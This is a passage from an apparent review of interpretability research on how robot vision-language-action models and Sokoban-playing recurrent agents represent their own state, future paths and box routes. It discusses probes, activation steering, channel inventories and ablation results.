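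A network that stores only a mixture of a robot property and an environment property can also seem to represent mainly one of them, if that one varied more in training. *Sequential Dexterity* (2023), which trains robot hands to chain several skills, varies friction separately for the robot and the object. It multiplies the robot's friction by a factor b between 0.7 and 1.3 and the object's by a factor w between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose for simplicity that grip depends on the average of b and w, and that a network stores only this average. The variance of b is 0.03 and that of w is 0.083, so the best linear probe has an R² of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.083), or 0.26, for the robot's friction and 0.74 for the object's, although both scores come from the same stored number, as in the corridor.

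An experiment can test whether the network keeps a separate estimate of its fingertips' friction by giving the hand several objects in turn while the fingertips stay the same. An ideal observer can average the grip over n objects, which gives an R² for fingertip friction of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.083/n). This rises from 0.26 with one object to 0.64 with five and 0.78 with ten. A probe for fingertip friction should improve in a similar way if the network keeps a separate estimate, but should stay at 0.26 if the network stores only the current grip.

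An intervention could then test whether the policy uses the two estimates separately. If it does, lowering the represented friction of the fingertips should make the hand grip every later object more firmly, while lowering the object's represented friction should affect the grip only until the object changes.

### Vision-language-action models

Recent probing of robots has mostly moved to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then fine-tune it to imitate recorded expert movements. OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, the models discussed here, are trained this way, so they serve as comparisons for agents trained by reward.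 Such a model may encode a variable because the variable helps predict what a demonstrator would do next, whether or not it helps complete the task.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found easily decodable information in these models' activations about the pose of the end effector (the gripper at the end of the arm), the state of objects and the phase of the task. This information covers both the robot and its environment, but the two are hard to tell apart during manipulation. While a gripper holds a bowl, the bowl's position is the gripper's position plus a fixed offset, so a probe for one can rely on the other. Failed grasps are especially useful for separating them because the gripper moves away while the bowl stays behind.

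Bhardwaj and colleagues probed π0.5 for task progress. They fitted a linear probe to 300 successful demonstrations, labelling step t of a demonstration of length T with 1 − t/T, the share of time remaining. During new attempts, they flagged a failure when the decoded progress fell too far behind the usual pace. This method detected failures with a ROC AUC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six tasks with a physical robot.

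Progress depends on both the arm and the objects. If the gripper misses the bowl and carries on to the plate, a probe that relies on the arm's pose would indicate normal progress, while one that relies on the bowl would indicate a delay. Sorting the failures by whether the arm kept moving as usual would help show which information the probe was using.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that such probes estimate a quantity's current value, whereas a robot's decisions often depend on its future value. Their linear probe computes ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩, where λ(x) is the activation vector in state x and the weights γ(u) depend on a candidate sequence of actions u. They prove that, under certain conditions, a representation exists from which such a probe can predict future values as accurately as desired. The proof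 does not guarantee that training produces such a representation, but they report that linear probes on a version of OpenVLA were competitive with more flexible probes.

Probes like these could show whether a model distinguishes what it controls directly from what it can affect only by contact. An upward movement always raises the gripper, but it raises the bowl only if the gripper is holding it. The candidate action should therefore have almost no effect on the bowl's predicted height until the gripper has grasped the bowl.

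### Steering a robot arm from the inside

The interventions on these models provide good evidence that they use representations of their next movement. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They matched the features to a fixed list of concepts, some describing the current situation, such as the gripper holding the bowl, and others describing the coming action, such as the gripper closing. They counted a feature's name as reliable only if it still fitted on episodes that they had not used to choose it.

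They then held single features at a high value while OpenVLA controlled the arm. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Random features held at the same strength did not steer the arm. The robot's next movement can therefore be decoded from OpenVLA's representations, and OpenVLA uses those representations to control the arm. This test of use is stricter than those in most of the navigation and Atari studies.

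Häon and colleagues obtained a similar but weaker result with groups of neurons selected by their associated words. In OpenVLA, activating neurons associated with "fast" moved the end effector 27.73% further on average than activating neurons associated with "slow". The size of the effect varied widely between settings.

Both studies steered the arm's upcoming movement, so they don't show whether the models represent the arm's current position separately from the positions of objects. Several of the situations on Ahmed and colleagues' list, such as the gripper being near the bowl, relate the arm's position to an object's. Features for these situations help explain failures. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the policy has probably closed the gripper too early. But the policy could represent nearness without separately representing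 the position of the gripper or the bowl, as with the stored distance in the corridor.

### What supplying proprioception changes

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, trained versions of π0.5 with and without the robot's state as input. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, the version with only cameras and instructions succeeded in 54.6% of attempts. Five versions that added the robot's state in different ways succeeded in 55.7% to 57.7%. Only for the best of these, which wrote the state into the prompt as text, did the 95% confidence interval for the improvement exclude zero (0.2 to 6.1 percentage points).

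The effects varied by task. Supplying the state as text raised success on pick-and-place tasks from 61.7% to 68.7%, but added only 1.6 points on tasks with doors, drawers and other jointed objects. Supplying it as continuous values alongside the images and instructions added 6.1 points on tasks with jointed objects, but slightly reduced success with knobs and switches.

The small overall gain suggests that the three camera views, including one from the robot's wrist, already contain most of the information about the arm that the model needs. The version without proprioception is therefore better for probing the arm's pose, because its network has to infer the pose from images. Comparing its probe scores with those of an untrained network and of the version that receives the pose would show how much of this information the model computes and how much it passes on from its input.

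Zhao and colleagues also warn that "proprioceptive" is too narrow a name for their input. Seven of its 16 numbers give the position and orientation of the robot's mobile base in the room. These are part of the robot's own state, but they describe where it is rather than how its body is arranged. An improvement from this input could therefore come from better localisation in the kitchen rather than from sensing the arm.

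## Sokoban: decoding the agent's future moves and the boxes' future paths

The edits to OpenVLA steered a robot arm's next movement. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have decoded routes that run to the end of an episode, and have redirected an agent by editing them. These include the route the agent will walk and the routes along which it will push boxes. The agent's walk is part of its own state, but the boxes' routes depend on both the agent and the board.

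### The game and the network

When the agent steps into a box's square, the box moves one square in the same direction. The agent cannot pull a box or push one into a wall or another box. A box in a corner can therefore never be moved, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, earns 10 when all four targets are full, and loses 0.01 for each step. An episode ends when the agent solves the level or after about 120 steps.

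The agent that Bush and colleagues studied receives the whole board at every step, with each square encoded as one of seven types, such as a wall, a box or the agent itself. The input therefore includes the agent's current position but not its future path.

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an architecture that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for each of the 64 squares, and updates a square's numbers mainly from the 3×3 patch around it. A summary of the whole board, made from each channel's average and maximum, lets distant squares influence one another quickly. The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move, which makes nine layer updates per move. Each run is called a tick, and the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer at the next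 tick.

Nothing in this design simulates the game or searches through possible moves. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues give each square two labels for direction of movement, one for the agent and one for boxes. The agent label is RIGHT if the agent will be moving right the next time it steps onto the square. The box label is RIGHT if the next box pushed off the square will move right. Either label is NEVER if the event it describes will not happen.

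Take a board of three rows (A to C, from top to bottom) and three columns (1 to 3), with no inner walls. The agent is at B1, the only box is at B2 and the target is at A3. The agent can solve this board in four moves: right, down, right, up. The first move pushes the box to B3, the next two bring the agent underneath it, and the last pushes it up to A3. A less efficient agent might take six moves: down, right, up, left, up, right. It would push the box up to A2 first and then right to A3. These are the labels at the start of each solution, with a dash for NEVER:

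| Square | Four moves: agent | Four moves: box | Six moves: agent | Six moves: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | – | UP | – |
| A2 | – | – | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| A3 (target) | – | – | – | – |
| B1 (agent) | – | – | LEFT | – |
| B2 (box) | RIGHT | RIGHT | UP | UP |
| B3 | UP | UP | – | – |
| C1 | – | – | DOWN | – |
| C2 | DOWN | – | RIGHT | – |
| C3 | RIGHT | – | – | – |

After the first move of the shorter solution, both labels for B2 become NEVER, because the agent will not return there.

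The two labels also overlap. To push a box off a square, the agent has to step onto that square in the same direction, so any square that holds a box now has identical agent and box labels. The labels can differ only on squares without a box, such as C2. A probe for one label can therefore rely partly on information about the other, much as a probe for a gripper's position can rely on information about the bowl the gripper is holding.

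### Decoding the labels

Bush and colleagues recorded the agent's activations over 3,000 episodes, and tested their linear probes on 1,000 episodes from other levels. One kind of probe reads only the 32 numbers at the square whose label it predicts. The other reads the 3×3 patch around that square, which gives it 1,440 parameters instead of 160. The baseline probes come in the same two sizes. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues list for the five classes gives these macro F1 values:

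| What the probe reads | Agent label, one square | Agent label, 3×3 | Box label, one square | Box label, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Reading the neighbouring squares roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds at most 0.08 to the scores from the activations. The network therefore stores most of the information about a square's future at that square's own position in its memory.

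The gap between 0.25 and 0.93 overstates how much the network has computed. A baseline that reads one square has only seven possible inputs, so it can only learn rules such as "boxes usually go right". Both one-square baselines had a precision of 0.2707 for RIGHT, which is consistent with each predicting RIGHT for squares with a box and NEVER almost everywhere else. The activations at one square, by contrast, already combine information from across the board. Bush and colleagues tried baselines that read patches of up to 7×7 squares, which narrowed the gap. A convolutional network trained to predict the labels from the whole board would show how much of the route anyone could infer without access to the agent.

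Bush and colleagues also tested other descriptions of the plan. Probes that predicted only whether the agent would visit a square did only slightly better than probes that also predicted the direction, so the network stores directions as well as which squares the agent will visit. The direction in which the agent leaves a square was moderately harder to decode from one square than the direction in which it arrives.

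Probes for the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten, did only slightly better than their baseline, even though they read a layer's entire memory and had 10,240 parameters. The network evidently ties its future moves to places on the board rather than keeping a linearly readable list such as "left, left, up". This part of its own state is therefore allocentric. This format leaves out the order of the moves, so where two planned paths cross or start from the same square, the arrows alone do not show which one the agent will follow first.

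### How a plan grows

Bush and colleagues studied how plans form by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks with an unchanged board. The macro F1 for both labels rose over these ticks in every layer.

This score compares the decoded plan with what the agent later did, so it rises whenever the network settles on a route, even a bad one. Levels in which the obvious first move is a mistake give better evidence that the plans themselves improved. Each has a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra time steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. In the examples Bush and colleagues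 show, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the plan for the first box changed once the path reached the entrance.

Some planned box routes grew from a box towards a target, others grew back from a target towards a box, and several could lengthen during the same tick. When two routes led to the same target, the network usually redirected one of them. It also abandoned routes that looked short but were impossible, such as one that required the agent to stand on a square it could not reach. The plan changed to go round a wall that the experimenters added across a route, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it changed in only some levels.

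Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent performs something like a bidirectional search. Their evidence for the growth patterns is a set of examples from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see, so it does not establish how often each pattern occurs. The network could also revise a bad route without comparing complete alternatives, by repeatedly correcting a single route wherever it conflicts with a wall, a box or another route.

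### Levels with no agent

Bush and colleagues also gave the network boards with walls, boxes and targets but no agent. Such boards never occurred in training, and no action could change them. The network still formed routes connecting boxes to targets, although in some levels the plan later disappeared.

The network still represented the boxes' routes when the agent's current position was missing from the input, so it does not need that position to construct them. This is evidence that the network can represent the boxes' routes separately from the agent's position. A representation that stored only the relation between the agent and each box could not produce this result.

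The examples don't establish that box routes are separable from the agent's future path, because they show only the box labels, and the network might have planned a walk for the missing agent too. They also don't show whether the routes would have been the same with an agent on the board. To test this, one could place the agent on each free square of the same level in turn, then remove it, and count how many box labels change. Some changes would be legitimate, since the agent's position can determine which boxes it can reach. But squares on a route that is equally good from every starting position should keep their labels.

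### Editing the routes

To make the network represent a square as RIGHT, for example, Bush and colleagues added the one-square probe's weight vector for RIGHT to the activations at that square. They tested this on two sets of 200 specially designed levels. In each level, the agent normally takes the shorter of two routes.

In the first set, the boxes are all in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short or a long path. The edit has two parts:

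1. At every step, add the NEVER vector to each square of the short path.
2. Add the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path, and stop once the agent has stepped there.

In the second set, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. The experimenters add the box label's NEVER vector along the short route. They also add a directional vector at the box's starting square until the box has moved. In both sets, an edit succeeds only if the agent solves the level by the longer route.

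As a control, they repeated each edit with random vectors of similar length. The table gives the average success rate over five trained or five random probes, with the standard deviation after each figure:

| Layer | Agent's path, trained vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, trained vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
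| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors clearly changed the agent's route, but the random vectors for the agent's path sometimes did too. Their five success rates had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one random vector must have diverted the agent in about 69% of levels or more. This may be because disturbing every square of a path is enough to make the agent avoid it. Five random draws are too few to show how common such vectors are. The box edits in layer 3 give the clearest comparison, with success rates of 80.6% for trained vectors and 4.1% for random ones, even though the agent edits had higher success rates.

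It is also unclear what the NEVER vector changes. The agent never steps onto a wall, so every wall square is labelled NEVER, and a probe fitted to all squares can partly rely on whether a square is a wall. Adding the probe's NEVER vector to the short path may therefore make the network treat the path as blocked. The agent would then take the long way round because its representation of the environment had changed, not because of a representation of its own future. Fitting the probe to floor squares alone would remove this ambiguity, as would checking that a probe for walls gives the same output before and after the edit.

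Bush and colleagues tested the directional vectors without the NEVER vectors. Success fell in both sets, but much more for the agent's path than for the box's. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares. The worry about walls therefore applies mainly to the agent edits.

In another 200 levels, the agent always failed because it pushed a box onto the target at the entrance to a corridor, which sealed the corridor off. The experimenters either marked the entrance as a square that the agent would step onto, or marked the box for a push in another direction. Both edits enabled the agent to solve some of these levels. In layer 2, the agent edit was highly successful and the box edit did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit.

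These results suggest that the agent's route and the boxes' routes have separate directions in the activations but depend on each other. Editing the representation of the agent's future path at one square changed where the agent pushed a box. The network seems to check the two kinds of route for conflicts somewhere between layers 2 and 3, as Bush and colleagues propose. The two representations could still be separable at the moment of the edit if the unedited one changes only afterwards, through the network's own computation. Decoding both routes at each tick after an edit would test this.

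### A second study with the opposite ranking

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, probed another DRC with three layers and three ticks. They trained it for two billion steps and tested their probes on a standard set of hard levels. Their probes read all three layers at once. Their box probe, like Bush and colleagues', predicts the direction a box will next leave a square. Their agent probe predicts the direction the agent will leave a square, whereas Bush and colleagues' predicts the direction it will arrive.

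They also used a more exact edit, which makes the smallest change to the activations that raises the probe's score for the chosen class to a target value α. If the score is 4 and α is 30, the edit moves the activations along the class's weight vector just far enough to add 26. It also sets the other classes' scores to zero. They applied this edit only at the current square of the agent or box, then checked whether the next move matched the chosen class.

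| What the probe predicts | F1 | Moves that followed the edit | At least one of three alternatives worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |

The last column counts a case as a success if any of three alternatives works without creating an obvious dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced this measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would trap a box. But three tries would succeed more often than one even without such resistance. If the tries were independent, the average rates would give 87%, 20% and 16%, close to the figures in the table. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the agent resists these edits.

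The box probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. The probe for the next box had a higher F1 than the agent probe, but using it to edit the network had hardly any effect. The order in which the agent will move the boxes is therefore another fact that one can decode from the network but not use to steer the agent.

In this study, box edits worked much better than agent edits, whereas Bush and colleagues found the reverse. The levels probably explain much of the difference. In the designed levels, both walking paths lead to the same boxes, so the agent can change its path without changing its plans for them. In a hard level, a different step often conflicts with the next push. If the network works out the agent's path from the box routes, the unedited box routes will restore the original path. The network can also override an edit at one square more easily than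 one that covers a whole path at every step.

Observations by Bush and colleagues also support this account. They noticed fewer mistakes in the decoded box routes than in the agent's own path, where most mistakes came when it was walking without pushing. They suspect that the network plans the pushes first and adds the walking afterwards. If so, Taufeeque and colleagues' edits to the agent's direction should succeed more often when the agent has several equally short ways to reach the next box, and hardly ever when it is midway through a series of pushes. Sorting the existing results of those edits by situation would test this.

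The studies also differ on whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that it stores a plan, changes it over time and acts on it. But they could not find a representation of how good each possible plan was, and the benefit of extra time did not track the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best.

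### Pausing before acting

This network sometimes walked in a small circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on levels of medium difficulty, most of which began within the first five steps.

The plans were less developed when the agent began to circle. The box probe's F1 was 51.1% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68.1% at the same time step in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. Making the agent stand still for six steps before it started moving removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the experimenters replaced each cycle with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent's later route matched the original for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

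New agents were also trained with the option to wait, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more often these agents waited, while the total number of steps spent in cycles (including waits) stayed about the same. The agents seem to move in cycles because the extra steps give the network time to improve its plan.

We might then ask whether the agent represents that its plan is unfinished. This would be a notable kind of own state because it concerns the agent's computation rather than its body or path. But the agent could circle without representing this. An unfinished plan may not produce a strong signal for any push, so the agent drifts between nearby squares, and training would preserve this habit if it prevented fatal mistakes. A probe for unfinished plans would need to succeed among boards of equal difficulty, because difficulty alone predicts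 both poor early plans and circling.

### When the plans appear, and in which networks

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and fitted new probes to each copy. Early in this period, both labels became much easier to decode, and the agent began to solve more levels when given five extra steps to think. The two measures were strongly correlated, but so are almost any two skills that improve during training. They also found a more specific relationship, in which better plans during the extra steps matched more levels solved afterwards.

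Probes also decoded the same labels from a DRC with one layer and nine ticks per move, and from another with nine layers and one tick. The nine-layer network represented the agent's path clearly only in layers 8 and 9, and the box routes only in layers 6 to 8. Editing the box routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe was more accurate in layer 8. Later layers may contain a copy of the plan that no longer determines the agent's pushes.

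A ResNet, which has no memory between moves and passes the board through 24 successive blocks of convolutions, gave similar results. Probes for the boxes' routes improved until about layer 10, and those for the agent's path until about layer 16. This order fits the idea that the network determines the boxes' routes before the agent's path. The edits were very successful in the first layer, where the probes had not yet reached their best scores.

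Taufeeque and colleagues decoded box routes from a DRC with just one layer and one tick (F1 of 72.3%), though its plans were less accurate further ahead. In these experiments, the agent's memory is laid out like the board, the game is exactly repeatable, and many moves are irreversible. Any of these features may encourage plans of this form.

Mini PacMan is a partial test of whether the result extends beyond Sokoban. A DRC eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues found little evidence that it represents the original agent label, which covers the whole episode, but more evidence for a version limited to the next 16 steps. Probes could predict from a single square whether the agent would go there, but needed the surrounding squares to predict its direction. The shorter range makes sense because the ghosts' movements soon make a long plan obsolete. These results are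 preliminary and include no interventions.

### Rediscovery by AI agents

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used the Sokoban work to test Station, an environment in which several AI agents choose and run their own research projects. They first divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts. They then gave the agents the game, a trained network and the question of whether such networks form plans, without the published answers or internet access.

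Over three runs, Station's reports recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 (75.8%). Station's agents were better at finding suitable probes than at showing how plans develop or intervening to change behaviour, and they did not recover the finding that plans grow in both directions. Other automated research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, often because they chose unsuitable probe targets at the start.

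This is some evidence that the probing results do not depend on one team's choices, but it is weaker than an independent replication because the task used the original experimental setup and Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. The language models may also have been trained on the published findings, though the lower-scoring systems used the same models. The failure to recover bidirectional growth does not count against that finding, but it still has the least systematic evidence.

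### Whose future is a box's path?

A box's current position depends only on the present board, but its box label, as Bush and colleagues formally define it, depends on the square, the present board, the boards the agent has already seen and the network's weights. On the 3×3 board, the box at B2 has the label RIGHT for the agent that needs four moves and UP for the one that needs six, even though the walls, box, target and rules are the same. In Breakout, by contrast, the ball follows the same path to the paddle's row whatever the player intends.

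A box label combines a fact about the environment (which pushes are possible) with a fact about the agent (which of them it will make), so the route isn't purely part of the agent's own state either. The agent can only choose among pushes that the board permits. To push the box at B2 to the right, it must be able to stand at B1, and B3 must be free. These conditions hold for any agent, however it prefers to play.

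High probe scores do not show how much the network represents the agent's own state and how much it represents the environment. Many Sokoban levels have only one sensible route for a box, so a network that had learned the rules could predict the route without representing anything about the agent's own preferences. To separate the two, a researcher could use boards on which two competent agents push the same box along different routes. The researcher would record the first agent's activations before either route begins, then train two probes on them, one to predict the first agent's route and the other to predict the second's. If the activations reflect the first agent's own choice, the first probe should do better on the squares where the routes differ.

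Adding a second player would separate the agent's own state from the environment's more sharply. Suppose the second player pushes two of the four boxes according to its own habits, and the trained agent can push only the other two. The future paths of the second player's boxes are then clearly part of the environment's state. If the network uses the same directions in its activations for all four boxes, it represents where boxes will go without marking who will move them. If it does mark who will move each box, a researcher should be able to switch that mark from the second player to the agent without changing the decoded path. The agent should then set off to push a box it had planned to avoid.

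## Sokoban: the channels that hold position, plan and next action

A linear probe on a Sokoban agent adds up many channels, so it can show that a square's activations contain the agent's future path without showing which channels carry it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined individual channels of the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues had probed in 2024, and found that many can be read without a probe. One channel, for example, is strongly active on every square from which the agent will push a box down.

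This approach bears directly on whether the agent's path and the boxes' paths are separable.

### An inventory of 96 channels

The researchers inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each of the network's three layers, and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | Where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in a given direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | squares from which the agent will move in a given direction |
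| Combined path | 29 | squares with future movement in two or more directions |
| Next action, on the grid | 4 | the agent's square, if its next move is in the channel's direction |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | the whole board, if the next move is in the channel's direction |
| Entities | 8 | targets and, in some channels, boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | no clear pattern |

They call the first three groups, 59 channels in all, the path channels. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term, meaning they represent movements about 10 to 50 steps ahead, while the rest cover roughly the next 10 steps. Only one of the ten agent channels is long-term. The network evidently keeps more information about distant pushes than distant walking, as we would expect if it plans pushes first.

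Because the labels came from visual inspection, the researchers checked them with linear regressions. These predicted each channel's activity from the current board, including the agent's position, and from the future movements of the agent and boxes. The average correlation was 66% for box channels, 51% for agent channels and 48% for combined channels, compared with 21%, 13% and 23% when the regressions used the current board alone. For the entity channels, the current board alone gave 71% and adding future movements raised this only to 77%, so these channels mostly represent the present.

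The unlabelled channels had a correlation of 40%, compared with 16% from the current board alone. The correlation for the combined channels wasn't much higher than 40%, so some of the unlabelled channels probably carry part of the plan too.

### Channels that mark the agent's own square

The researchers number layers from zero, so L0H26 is channel 26 in the hidden state of the first layer. It comes closest to marking only the agent's position. Its value is negative at the agent's square, and the researchers describe nothing else in its hidden state. L0H6 is positive at targets and negative at both boxes and the agent.

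The agent's square also appears in the gates of two other entity channels, L1H6 and L1H10. Gates are intermediate values that a layer combines to produce its hidden state. One of L1H6's gates marks the agent and, more faintly, the targets. Some of L1H10's gates mark the agent and the boxes together. Ablating L1H10 made a difference in 18 of 20 levels, but this doesn't show that the difference came from losing the agent's position.

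At the first tick of each step, L2H27 marks the agent's position with a negative activation at its square. By the last tick, the channel indicates across the whole board whether the agent will move left next. A probe that reads activations only after the last tick, as Bush and colleagues' probes did, could miss the position signal.

Two other channels may track elapsed time. In L1H9, activity on the outer walls rises steadily during an episode. In L2H25, activity on one square also rises in the second half of the episode, but the researchers could not tell whether it tracks time or expected reward.

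The agent's square is visible in every observation, so these position channels may do little more than copy it from the input. They are still useful to the network, which has to combine the agent's position with the planned path to choose a move.

### From a box's path to the agent's next move

Channels influence one another through kernels, small grids of weights that determine how activity at one square affects nearby squares in the next channel. Suppose the agent is at square 1 of a vertical corridor of seven squares, numbered from the top, with a box at square 3 and the target at square 7. The agent solves the puzzle by stepping down once and then pushing the box four times.

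The encoder, which processes the picture of the board, starts the path at both ends. In a simplified version, it activates the box-down channel at square 3, where the box is, and at square 6, just before the target. Extension kernels then lengthen both pieces one square at a time. A forward kernel spreads activity from square 3 to square 4, and a backward kernel spreads it from square 6 to square 5, where the two pieces meet. Negative contributions at the target and at walls stop the path from extending further.

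The agent-down channel copies this path one square higher, because an agent pushing a box down stands directly above it. In the real network, L1H18 copies L1H17 this way. The copy covers squares 2 to 5, from which the agent will make its four pushes. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which add the agent's walk to the box, here square 1.

The network now has to find the agent's next move among five planned moves. It does so partly by subtracting the box channel from the agent channel and partly by adding a signal at the agent's square. With every active square set to 1, the calculation is:

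| Square | Box-down | Agent-down | Agent-down minus box-down | With 1 added at the agent's square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (agent) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (box) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 (target) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction cancels the squares that both the agent and the box will leave by moving down. If the agent were already at square 2, directly behind the box, only its own square would remain positive. Here the subtraction leaves squares 1 and 2, and the position signal identifies square 1. In the network, L2H27 supplies this signal at the first tick. The agent-movement channels for each direction also suppress the next-action channels for the other three directions.

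By the second tick, the grid next-action channel for "down" is strongly active at the agent's square. Pooling copies the channel's highest value to every square of the corresponding pooled channel. The output layers use the pooled channels to select the move.

### Turns, competing routes and walls

Where a path has to turn, other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights than those that extend a path straight ahead, so the network tends to keep a path straight until something blocks it.

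The short-term box channels inhibit one another, so when several directions are active at the same square, the most active one soon suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes for a box. When they removed the connections between the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active. In the intact network, both were visible at first. The 2024 study had found no sign that the network represented several plans at once, so this is new evidence about whether it considers alternatives.

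The network seems to favour whichever route connects first with enough strength, rather than comparing the routes' lengths. That route is usually the shorter one, because paths grow one square at a time. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly completed routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. It chose the longer route when each had two squares left to fill in, but the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two.

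A path that runs into a wall picks up negative activity there, and the extension kernels carry this activity back along the path, weakening the path. To test this, the researchers found cases in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activity, then made that square's activity positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activity in short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

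They also tested the extension kernels by strengthening them. On boards much larger than those used in training, activity faded before the network completed a long path. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 allowed the network to solve winding levels of up to 25×25 squares, up from 15×15. This supports the claim that the extension kernels build the path, although the change also affected many other connections.

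### How a new observation erases a completed step

Once the agent has stepped from square 1 to square 2, the plan should no longer include a move from square 1. When the next observation shows the agent on square 2, encoder kernels that detect the agent send the path channels a signal opposite in sign to the plan, which cancels the completed step. Kernels that detect boxes do the same for box paths. After a push to the right, for example, they send a negative signal to the square just left of the box. The mechanism that stops paths from overrunning also keeps the extension kernels from refilling the erased square.

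On this account, the network removes a step from the plan because the picture has changed, and it needs no record of having moved. One could test this by moving the agent one square along its route between observations, without letting it act. If the network erases the step as usual, it tracks the agent's place on the route but not whether the agent's own action brought it there.

Some squares appear in the plan twice. For example, one box may have to be pushed right off a square, and another box may later have to be pushed down off the same square. The probe labels cover only the next push off the square, but the network can hold both by putting the later one in a long-term channel. The short-term channel for "right" suppresses the short-term channel for "down" until the first push is over. The later push then moves from its long-term channel into the short-term one.

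The plan therefore contains some information about order, which individual arrows on the board lack. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does to save steps.

### Removing the channels' memory

To find out which channels the network relies on for memory, the researchers set a channel's previous value to zero at each step and let the network recompute it from the new observation and the remaining channels. The ablation removes what the channel had stored, but the channel can still respond to the current board. These are the results on medium-difficulty levels:

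| Channels ablated | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The random-subset control removes as many channels as the last row does, so the larger effect of the path channels is not due to their number.

The network needs at least some of the other 37 channels despite their small effect. They include the next-action channels, which every move has to pass through, but the network recalculates these at each step. It can also read the agent's current position from the picture, so it only has to store the plan between steps.

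The researchers did not ablate the ten agent-movement channels separately from the box-movement channels. If the network works out most of the agent's path from the boxes' paths, erasing only the agent channels should do little harm, because the network could quickly restore them. Erasing only the box channels should do much more harm.

### Editing the channels

The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Over 10,000 steps, they counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the alternative actions. They compared the results with those of the 2024 probes:

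| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent probe (2024) | 20.7% |

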